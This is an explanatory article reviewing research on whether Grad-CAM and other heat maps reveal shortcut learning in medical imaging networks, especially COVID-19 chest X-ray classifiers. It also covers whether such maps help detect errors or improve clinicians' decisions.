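The maps only suggested that the networks relied on the markers, and the edits confirmed it. The figures in the table come from individual X-rays, so they show how much a marker can change a network's output, but not how often it determines the diagnosis.

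Even the performance that networks kept at new hospitals may not have come from detecting the disease. On images from other hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a network that detects sex will do better than chance at both. Differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They didn't measure this share directly, but the conclusion is reasonable because performance dropped sharply at new hospitals and some shortcuts remained available there.

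### Hiding everything except the lungs

If markers and corners are the problem, removing them is an obvious remedy. Teixeira and colleagues did this with 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, divided into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. One network outlined the lungs, and the software blacked out everything else and cropped the image. The researchers trained three types of classifier, once on whole X-rays and once on the lungs alone.

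They criticised the common practice of showing Grad-CAM and LIME maps for only a couple of examples, which might have been picked to support a particular conclusion. Instead, they calculated maps for every test image and combined them into one heat map per classifier and diagnosis. When the classifiers were given whole X-rays, the combined maps often highlighted the top corners, where many hospitals print text such as "AP Portable". Doctors use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, so a classifier could use this text to help predict COVID-19. When the classifiers were given only the lungs, every combined map showed the shape of the lungs, although one classifier's map for other pneumonia also highlighted areas outside them.

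The researchers also trained the same types of network to identify where an X-ray had come from. The table shows the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision ($P$), the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall ($R$), the share of real cases that the network finds. The formula is $2PR/(P+R)$, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | COVID-19, whole X-ray | COVID-19, lungs only | Source, whole X-ray | Source, lungs only |
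|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The networks with the worse-looking maps were better at detecting COVID-19 in this dataset. Teixeira and colleagues reasonably preferred the networks that were given only the lungs, since text in the corner of an image won't help at a hospital that prints different text. But a map that stays on the lungs is much less informative when the rest of the image is black.

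More importantly, the networks could still identify the source fairly well. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that this result is hard to interpret, because 418 of the 503 COVID-19 X-rays came from one source and nearly all the normal ones came from another. A network that detected the disease itself could guess the source from the diagnosis. The score of 0.78 therefore doesn't show whether the lungs contained a shortcut or only the disease.

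In a further test, Teixeira and colleagues trained the networks on COVID-19 X-rays from some sources and tested them on COVID-19 X-rays from others, again showing only the lungs. The best network had an F1 of 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.9. They took this as evidence that it recognised COVID-19 and not the source. But as they point out, most of the negative X-rays in both the training and test sets came from the same collection, so a network could still have done well by recognising that collection and labelling its X-rays negative.

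Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) found that hiding the background made even less difference. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, they tested five networks on four datasets. Setting every pixel outside the lungs to zero didn't change performance, and the dataset bias remained. They concluded that networks trained on combined datasets tend to learn where an X-ray came from rather than whether the patient has COVID-19. The clues to an X-ray's source must have been inside the lungs, or perhaps in their outline.

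### Naming the dataset from the lungs

*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) provides the clearest example of a heat map centred on the lungs when the network wasn't diagnosing disease. The networks were trained only to identify which of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish, a chest X-ray came from. The collections cover many of the same diseases, so recognising a disease wouldn't be enough to identify the collection.

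They tried to make the task hard. They took 100,000 images from each collection, saved them all in the same format with the same compression, resized them and standardised the brightness of each one. No patient appeared in both the training and the test images. In one version they cropped the X-rays to the lungs and covered the top corners with black patches, and in another they kept only the lungs, the heart and the large vessels nearby. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. These are the F1 scores for their best network, a ResNet-50:

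| What the network saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| X-ray cropped to the lungs, corners covered | 99.3% |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0% |
| Lungs and heart, cut into patches and shuffled | 96.1% |
| Lungs and heart, every pixel shuffled | 57.8% |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6% |

Shuffling every pixel destroys the anatomy and leaves only the mix of brightness values, yet the network still did more than twice as well as guessing. Shrinking the cropped X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels, far too small for a doctor to read, lowered the score only to 93.7%. Dack and Dai conclude that the collections differ mainly in brightness and texture. Organ shape also contributes, as the result for the outlines shows.

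The Grad-CAM maps for the first two versions highlighted mainly the lungs. In a paper about COVID-19, readers could have taken them as evidence that the network was detecting signs of infection. The maps may well have been faithful, because the network could classify the images from the lungs, but using the lungs doesn't necessarily mean detecting disease in them.

A COVID-19 dataset can contain the same kind of shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains a shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular early dataset, but neither did in three other datasets, which medical professionals had curated.

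Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image. When a network relies on them, the lungs are a likely place for the map to highlight, because they fill much of the picture and contain a lot of texture. Blacking out the background doesn't remove these cues, since the lungs are as sharp or as blurred as the rest of the X-ray.

### Better data and good-looking maps

Training on proper hospital records may not be enough to make a network's lung-centred maps trustworthy. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published models on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. They tested the models on 11,204 cases from Leeds, which had supplied no training data. The models' AUROCs there were between 0.65 and 0.78, whereas many of the original papers had reported values above 0.90.

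This is close to the results of *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022), whose model scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets and found about half of the positive cases. These scores are respectable for a disease that often doesn't show on an X-ray, and they suggest that most of the near-perfect scores of 2020 came from how developers assembled their datasets.

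Harkness and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for the best model, but only for positive cases from Leeds that the model classified correctly. The maps consistently highlighted regions that made clinical sense, often the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. Finer gradient maps highlighted similar areas, but also heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and text.

Neither result is easy to interpret. The heart's margins look different depending on the direction of the X-ray beam. Front-to-back X-rays, which are common when a patient is too ill for the standard position, made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones. The model also produced more false positives on these images. A highlighted area near the heart could therefore make clinical sense even if the model was using beam direction as another shortcut.

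The highlighted wires and tubes are also weak evidence of shortcuts. According to the methods section, the finer maps came from Guided BackProp, which tends to trace sharp edges whether or not the network relies on them. Harkness and colleagues are rightly cautious, saying only that the devices may represent shortcuts. Editing the wires out of the X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, would have been a better test.

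The same model did much worse than a reader would expect from its maps. On X-rays from a hospital in Granada, it missed about 94% of the cases radiologists had graded as mild, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. In Leeds it often confused COVID-19 with other kinds of pneumonia. Maps of correct positive cases can't reveal either problem. A doctor would also need to see maps of the missed cases and the false alarms. If those highlighted the same parts of the lungs, the doctor could tell little from the highlighted area about whether the diagnosis was right.

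Cropping the images to the chest didn't help. It made the models slightly worse in Leeds, and their performance still differed by sex and ethnicity. Tubes, wires and differences in bone density remain visible inside the crop.

Harkness and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether the triage pipeline's model relied on a shortcut. The pipeline's test set contained 38 X-rays that the original radiology reports had called normal, although the patients had tested positive for COVID-19. The model labelled 17 of them as COVID-19, while none of the seven radiologists got more than two right. The model may have detected faint disease that people miss, but a shortcut could produce the same result because it would work just as well on a normal lung as on an infected one. On the X-rays from Granada, which all came from the same type of scanner, Harkness and colleagues' best model missed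 99% of the positive cases in which radiologists saw no signs of disease.

The two models and their patients differ, so this comparison can't establish that the triage model used a shortcut, but it shows why the developers needed more than Grad-CAM to rule one out. The triage model's external scores of 0.839 and 0.798 are better evidence in its favour, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work at more than one hospital.

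### What the maps could support

The best case for the COVID-19 heat maps is that they helped researchers find shortcuts. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) retested three published models that had AUROCs above 0.93 on COVIDx. The models did far worse on outside data and couldn't tell which patients in a realistic sample from Leeds had COVID-19. Their Grad-CAM maps commonly highlighted bone and soft tissue, even in one case where a model correctly predicted COVID-19 with a probability of 0.938. Teixeira and colleagues' combined maps highlighted the printed text in the corners of the images. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted markers and shoulders, which the team then edited. Without the maps, the team would have had to guess which of many features to edit.

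A map that highlights the lungs can also provide some reassurance. How much depends on how often a network that relies on a shortcut would produce a similar map. Suppose 80% of the maps from a sound network highlight the lungs, compared with 20% from a network that reads corner markers. A map that highlights the lungs would then multiply the odds that the network is sound, rather than reading markers, by four. But if a network that relies on contrast also highlights the lungs in 80% of its maps, such a map can't help distinguish it from a sound one. The early COVID-19 papers could therefore have used their maps, if they had shown enough of them, to argue against a crude reliance on markers, but not to argue that the networks had recognised an infection.

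Better data can do more to justify that claim. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative X-rays, and that clinicians should help identify possible shortcuts. More specific training can also help. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reports that radiologists' annotations significantly reduced dataset bias, and that the resulting model screened for COVID-19 about as well as radiologists who had only the X-ray.

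Hospitals seem to have avoided most of the harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably rarely or never used the models his team had studied, partly because they could diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. There was evidence that several hospitals had deployed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason.

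Later papers still treat well-placed maps as evidence that a model is reliable. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review, credits AI systems for COVID-19 with "excellent interpretability" because they highlight critical lesions, and concludes that they provide reliable support for clinicians. This highlighting comes from attention mechanisms, not Grad-CAM, but the inference is the same, and the 2026 study of fracture detection also makes it.

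## Can a heat map warn that the model is wrong?

In tests, heat maps have been better at revealing that a model relies on a shortcut than at showing that its answer for one patient is wrong. A developer looking for a shortcut can study hundreds of maps and then edit the images to check a suspicion, which is how DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that their COVID-19 networks relied on markers. A doctor who wants to know whether one diagnosis is wrong has only the map of that patient's X-ray.

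### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows every shortcut a real network has learned, so researchers plant one and check whether the heat maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the shortcut.

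They tested fifteen kinds of map, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided BackProp, LIME and SHAP, but not Grad-CAM. For comparison, they used the network's map of the background without an animal, with the area where the animal would be blanked out. The similarity to this reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, so all fifteen methods picked up the background.

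People were less sure what to do with this information. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that used the background as a shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants rejected a network with a scrambled last layer much more firmly, but they did so because its answers were obviously wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

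The maps also did little to reveal wrong labels in the training data, another common flaw. Adebayo and colleagues swapped 10% of the labels, then compared maps of the same picture from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its incorrect label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

### A hospital tag and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, repeated the experiment with X-rays of hands and knees. For the hand X-rays, the networks had to place a child in one of five stages of bone development. The team added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to every training image from one stage. They called a network flawed if adding the same feature to other images switched its prediction to that stage for more than 85% of them,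 and sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

For a flawed network, the ideal map highlights only the planted signal. The table shows how similar the actual maps for hand X-rays were to this ideal. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Planted signal in the image | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
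| Tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as much when the network didn't rely on it as when it did. Guided BackProp did best in the first row but also gave the strongest false alarm in the second, as one would expect from a method that traces sharp edges. None of the four methods revealed the blur.

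An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without one. For these images, the similarity between the flawed network's maps and the sound network's maps was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided BackProp. With the first three methods, the two networks' maps differed noticeably, but an engineer would have no sound network for comparison. Arun and colleagues also found with chest X-rays that even two sound networks can produce different maps.

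The 2022 study also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, and warned some of them about possible shortcuts. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound network and 3 for the flawed one, with or without a warning. People who saw no explanation gave the flawed network a 4. The maps made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the flawed network. The median fell to 2 only in the group that had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures a network's response to a concept defined in advance with example images.

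*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. It finds that explanations often contain a lot of information about a planted shortcut, though people can't see it. If so, software that analyses the maps might detect shortcuts that a human viewer would miss.

### Testing Grad-CAM on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) included Grad-CAM among the methods they tested and used a realistic diagnosis, an enlarged heart on X-rays from Stanford's large CheXpert collection. They planted one of three flaws in the images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area across the bottom. The flaw appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, and in the same proportion of the positive test images. At 100%, the classifiers' AUROC was almost 1.

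To score a map, they calculated how much of the planted flaw its top 10% of pixels covered. They used only images in which adding the flaw reversed the diagnosis, to be sure that the network relied on it. A good method should score near 0 for a network trained without the flaw and higher as the flaw becomes more common in the training data.

Guided BackProp and Grad-CAM did poorly. Guided BackProp's score was about the same whether or not the network relied on the flaw. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that SHAP scores whole regions of the image, and one region can easily cover a small tag. Attri-Net, a network that draws a map for each disease and then calculates its diagnosis from the maps, had the best balance and was the only method that made the lines recognisable to a person.

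The scoring does not penalize a map for also highlighting other parts of the image. But it can understate how well a map finds a large flaw, because the top 10% of pixels can cover at most half of a dark area that fills a fifth of the image. For an existing network, Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP.

### Why a tag shows up and a change in contrast doesn't

A heat map shows where, and a tag has a definite place. Overall brightness or contrast doesn't. Suppose a network's score is simply $c$ times the average brightness of an X-ray with 50,176 pixels:

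$$s = \frac{c}{50{,}176}\sum_i x_i$$

The gradient is then $c/50{,}176$ at every pixel, so a gradient map is uniform. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel $c\,x_i/50{,}176$, so its map is a faint copy of the X-ray. After scaling, the bones and the heart would be red, and a viewer could easily think the network had based its answer on the heart.

The maps missed the blur in the hand X-rays even though it was confined to one area, the background. One likely reason is that blurring removes detail, which leaves few edges for a map to highlight. The background is also nearly black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives it almost no importance.

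Whether a heat map works as a warning also depends on what the viewer knows. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to choose images that contain it and to draw the map for the class the shortcut predicts. Both steps require the viewer to suspect the shortcut already. A map can raise that suspicion if it shows a red patch on a tag, but it usually won't if the patch is on the lungs.

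Other tests are better suited to diffuse shortcuts. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, trains networks on blank patches of background 20 pixels wide. If such a network beats chance, the images must contain clues that have nothing to do with their subject. When the images have no blank background, Erukude cuts them into tiles and shuffles the tiles, or applies mathematical transforms that separate fine detail from coarse. These methods show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a particular network uses it.

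Heat maps can still suggest that a model uses a shortcut involving location. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) investigates why a DenseNet detected collapsed lungs better than a ResNet on CheXpert, but worse on X-rays from another collection. In 15 of the DenseNet's 18 confident and correct diagnoses on the new images, the Grad-CAM map concentrated on the upper right lung. Collapsed lungs caused by medical procedures, such as inserting a catheter on the right side, are overrepresented in CheXpert, so the network may have learned to favour that area. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. It is not conclusive, because some of the 18 patients may really have had air there.

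### Wrong answers at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues ran the largest test of whether maps can identify individual errors. They trained DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection and tested both networks on 21,834 other X-rays from the same collection, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network.

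Each network flagged a finding when it gave that finding a probability above a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false positives, depending on the network and the source of the images, so a warning sign on those flags would have been valuable.

For a new patient there is no expert outline to compare the map with. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used something software can find automatically, the region containing the lungs and heart. They measured how strongly a map is concentrated there with a score called anatomical enrichment:

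$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total value inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers 60% of an X-ray and contains 90% of the map's total, $E = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. The division matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently. With a tighter crop, the chest region might cover 75% of the image, and the same 90% would give $E = 1.2$.

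If implausible maps were a sign of error, correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The model's own confidence is the natural alternative warning sign. Chapagai and colleagues measured it mainly by the decision margin, the distance between the class score and the score at the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 20%, a probability of 82% has a margin of $1.52 - (-1.39) = 2.91$ in log-odds. They also checked how closely the model's probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed.

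The first two rows of the table show the AUROC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. The last row shows how this AUROC changed when the researchers added enrichment to a detector that already combined both measures of confidence. They fitted the detector to half of the NIH test patients and tested it on everyone else.

| DenseNet-121 | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
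| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment to confidence | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at NIH and Stanford. It was informative in Hanoi, but less so than the margin, and adding it to the detector there made the results worse. The transformer's enrichment scores ranged from 0.522 to 0.536, and adding them changed its results by less than 0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment for either network at any site.

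The margin was a modest but useful guide. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. That fell to 42.1% in the half with the largest margins and to 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, keeping only the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Why the wrong flags looked right

A false positive occurs when something in the image, usually in the chest, provides strong enough evidence of disease to push the score past the threshold. If a network mistakes overlapping blood vessels for a nodule, the map highlights the vessels, which are in the lung, as a nodule would be. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags, right or wrong, had an enrichment below 1.

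DenseNet's class activation map only divides the class score among image locations, but it could still have helped by showing where the evidence was. Among flagged findings, enrichment and the margin were almost unrelated, with correlations no stronger than 0.15. Enrichment therefore contained information that the margin didn't, but that information had little to do with whether the answer was right.

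The maps were also poor at marking the disease. DenseNet's Grad-CAM peak fell inside the expert's mark for 49% of findings at NIH, 54% at Stanford and 33% in Hanoi. The transformer's peak did so for 19%, 37% and 22%. DenseNet's map located 96% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but only 5% of thickened linings of the lung in Hanoi. A doctor who rejected every flag with a misplaced peak would discard many correct flags.

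### A warning sign that reversed

At NIH, after adjusting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was a sign that a flag was correct, so the same rule shifted the detector's error estimates in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps from DenseNet changed in the same way between the two sites, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

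Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network flagged and how often each was wrong. For example, suppose a network makes 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment of 1.7, and 100 flags for fluid around the lung, all with an enrichment of 1.4. At one hospital, 30% of the heart flags and 60% of the fluid flags are correct. At another, 60% of the heart flags and 30% of the fluid flags are correct. Within either finding, enrichment can't separate correct flags from wrong ones because it is the same for every flag. But if we pool all 200 flags, its AUROC is 0.35 at the first hospital and 0.65 at the second.

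The real data fit this explanation. The researchers looked separately at each finding and site with enough flags. For DenseNet, enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 cases, while the margin beat chance in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 cases.

Refitting the detector with labelled X-rays from Hanoi gave enrichment a positive weight, but DenseNet's AUROC for wrong flags rose by only 0.009, which could have been chance. The same labelled X-rays would be more useful for adjusting the thresholds. At Stanford, DenseNet still ranked X-rays for oedema (fluid in the lungs) well (AUROC 0.83), but at the NIH threshold it caught only 0.8% of cases, down from 42.4% at NIH.

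### The exception for missed findings

Enrichment was more informative when the network had not flagged a finding. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, probably because the network had detected the disease but the evidence fell just short of the threshold. In Hanoi, the AUROC for DenseNet's unflagged findings was 0.221, which is well below chance, so reversing the ranking would give a useful 0.779.

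The margin already captured most of this, since a near miss has a score close to the threshold. A detector fitted at NIH gained less than 0.01 from enrichment, but refitting with local labels brought gains of 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. These are the best results for heat maps in the study, but they come from an exploratory analysis added later, and a hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit.

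The study tested only one summary of each map, enrichment, which uses the same chest region for all twelve findings. A radiologist would notice if the map for an enlarged heart highlighted the top of a lung. No radiologists judged the maps, so the results can't rule out that they would do better. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the "false" positives in that set were probably real disease. Radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images, but the Stanford set had only 10 lesions and 16 collapsed lungs.

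Other recent work supports this. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined maps of false positives in the Hanoi collection and warn that a plausible map can accompany a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ademola and Bodhani that combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to refer to a doctor. It found marginal gains but used a single dataset, so it couldn't have detected a reversal between hospitals.

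### Recognising unfamiliar images

Maps may be more useful for detecting that an image is unlike the training data. Chapagai and colleagues found that for five of six findings, DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest in Stanford's images than in NIH's. A hospital could monitor the average concentration to detect a change in its images. But for some findings the transformer's maps were more concentrated on the chest in Stanford's images, and a shift alone doesn't show whether the diagnoses have become less reliable.

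Looking at the maps isn't a dependable way to spot unfamiliar images. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothes and the other only on handwritten digits. The maps looked fairly alike, with a similarity of 0.69, although their pixel rankings were unrelated. A viewer could have accepted the digit network's map as an explanation, even though that network had no way to classify clothes.

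Software can do better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, start from the idea that familiar images produce maps focused on a few important regions. Their method, MECAM, has three steps:

1. Draw class activation maps at several depths of the network and combine them into one map $M$, with values from 0 to 1.
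2. Multiply each pixel by $1 - M$, which fades the highlighted regions.
3. Measure how much the network's internal features change. A large change suggests a familiar image, and a small one an unfamiliar image.

They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions or on microscope images of tissue, then mixed in chest X-rays. The table shows the AUROC for separating the familiar images from the X-rays. The confidence column uses the highest softmax probability.

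| Network and training images | Confidence | Grad-CAM | MECAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin | 0.746 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| ResNet-50, skin | 0.547 | 0.659 | 0.992 |
| ResNet-18, tissue | 0.931 | 0.662 | 0.984 |
| ResNet-50, tissue | 0.975 | 0.747 | 0.997 |

MECAM beat confidence in every comparison, which is the most favourable result for heat maps as an alarm. Ordinary Grad-CAM beat confidence on skin but lost to it on tissue. But the task was easy by clinical standards, because it involved telling apart images as different as a chest X-ray and a photograph of a mole. Telling one hospital's X-rays from another's is much harder. A network can also be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about a familiar one.

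### How far to trust confidence instead

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base their monitoring on the model's confidence, which requires no extra computation and is hard to improve on. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a different method, which alters an image slightly and checks whether the prediction stays the same. This method was worse than confidence at finding ordinary errors and helped only in two settings where confidence itself was unreliable.

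Other signals inside a network can add evidence that it is wrong when the images change, even if a heat map is a poor way to extract that evidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether an image's internal features are typical of the class the network chose. Combined with the network's confidence, the detector matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images.

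Confidence is most useful when a hospital can refer uncertain cases to a doctor. *MedJev* (2026) presents a model that answers questions about medical images by scoring every possible answer. Its accuracy was 62.33% on all 36,286 test examples and 92.67% on the 14.4% where its confidence was highest. If a hospital used the model only for those examples, doctors would have to handle the other 85.6%.

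A chatbot's stated confidence deserves less trust than a calculated probability. According to *Answer or Defer?* (2026), audits of medical models that describe brain scans found that their stated confidence averaged 0.82 to 0.97 on wrong answers. But a calculated probability can also be high when a shortcut produces the answer.

Even a reliable warning can have unintended effects. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

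## Do clinicians decide better when they see a heat map?

A heat map nearly always appears beside the model's answer, so researchers who want to know what the map adds have to separate the two. Suppose radiologists read 80 of 100 X-rays correctly on their own, and 87 when they see both the AI's answer and a heat map. Researchers can't tell from these results how many of the seven extra correct readings, if any, are due to the map. To find out, they can add a condition in which the radiologists see the answer without the map. If the radiologists then read 86 correctly, the answer accounts for six of the extra correct readings and the map for one.

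The test cases should also include some that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right on every test case, doctors do best by copying it, and any map that leads them to copy it more often will raise their accuracy. At a hospital where the AI makes mistakes, the same map could lead them to copy those too.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested all three conditions with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, many of them still in training. The surgeons judged from 25 brain MRI scans whether each tumour was a lower-grade glioma or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind. For each scan, they first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because its maps were the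 most faithful to this model in their tests.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a heat map. The AI's answer made a statistically significant difference, but the 0.8 points added by the map could easily have been chance. A study that hadn't tested the AI's answer without the map would have reported a six-point gain for AI with heat maps. The AI alone scored 88.0% on these scans, so even with both kinds of help, the surgeons did about as well as if they had copied its answer every time.

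Jin and colleagues also counted how individual decisions changed. The table regroups their counts by whether the AI was right.

| Correct decisions | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| With the AI's answer | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| With the answer and the map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The AI's answer led the surgeons to correct 36 mistakes and to abandon 8 correct judgements. The map changed only 13 of the 759 decisions, improving 9 and worsening 4. When the AI was wrong, the surgeons with the map were still less accurate than they had been with no help.

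The evidence about the AI's wrong answers is limited because it was wrong on only three of the 25 scans. The map also came last, after each surgeon had answered twice, which may have made them reluctant to change their answer. An experiment that gave the map to one group and withheld it from another would avoid this second problem.

The map might not have helped because the surgeons had to decide what kind of tumour they were looking at, and a red patch over the tumour is compatible with either answer. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that the maps contained no descriptions of clinical features or reasons that could help a surgeon recognise a wrong answer.

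A map that looked wrong did not reliably mean that the answer was wrong, either. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their own judgement. In two of the paper's examples, the map beside a correct answer averaged 3.1 and the map beside a wrong answer averaged 4.1. Chapagai and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays, where the maps of false positives were usually about as well placed as those of correct findings.

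About two-thirds of the surgeons asked for a map on fewer than 30% of the scans, although they were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI. Their average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures, before they had seen any maps. After they had used the AI and its maps, their average trust was 6.6.

### Integrated Gradients in the eye clinic

An earlier experiment with the same three conditions had a less neutral result. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade diabetic eye disease in 1,796 retinal photographs. They graded without the model's help, with its predicted grades, or with the predicted grades and an Integrated Gradients map.

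The ophthalmologists detected 79.4% of the moderate or worse cases on their own, 87.5% when they saw the model's grades, and 88.7% when they also saw the heat map. As with the neurosurgeons, most of the benefit came from the model's answer. But on patients without disease, the ophthalmologists were less accurate with the grades and map than on their own. One possible reason is that a scaled map has a bright spot even when the retina is healthy, and a doctor may mistake it for a lesion.

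### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead a doctor to report a fracture that isn't there because the software flagged it, or to overlook a real one because the software didn't. A heat map could reduce this bias by exposing a bad reason for the software's answer, or increase it by making a wrong answer look well founded.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, is the best test of these possibilities. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. All the clinicians saw an AI model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half also saw heat maps.

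Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia because of their age. The maps beside the biased predictions highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a fair chance of noticing the bias.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of help.

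| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heat maps in both comparisons. But the ranges of uncertainty for the two standard-model results overlap heavily, and the difference for the biased model was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the biased model's predictions with a map were still about nine points less accurate than clinicians with no AI, so any protection the maps offered was far too weak to make up for the biased model's errors.

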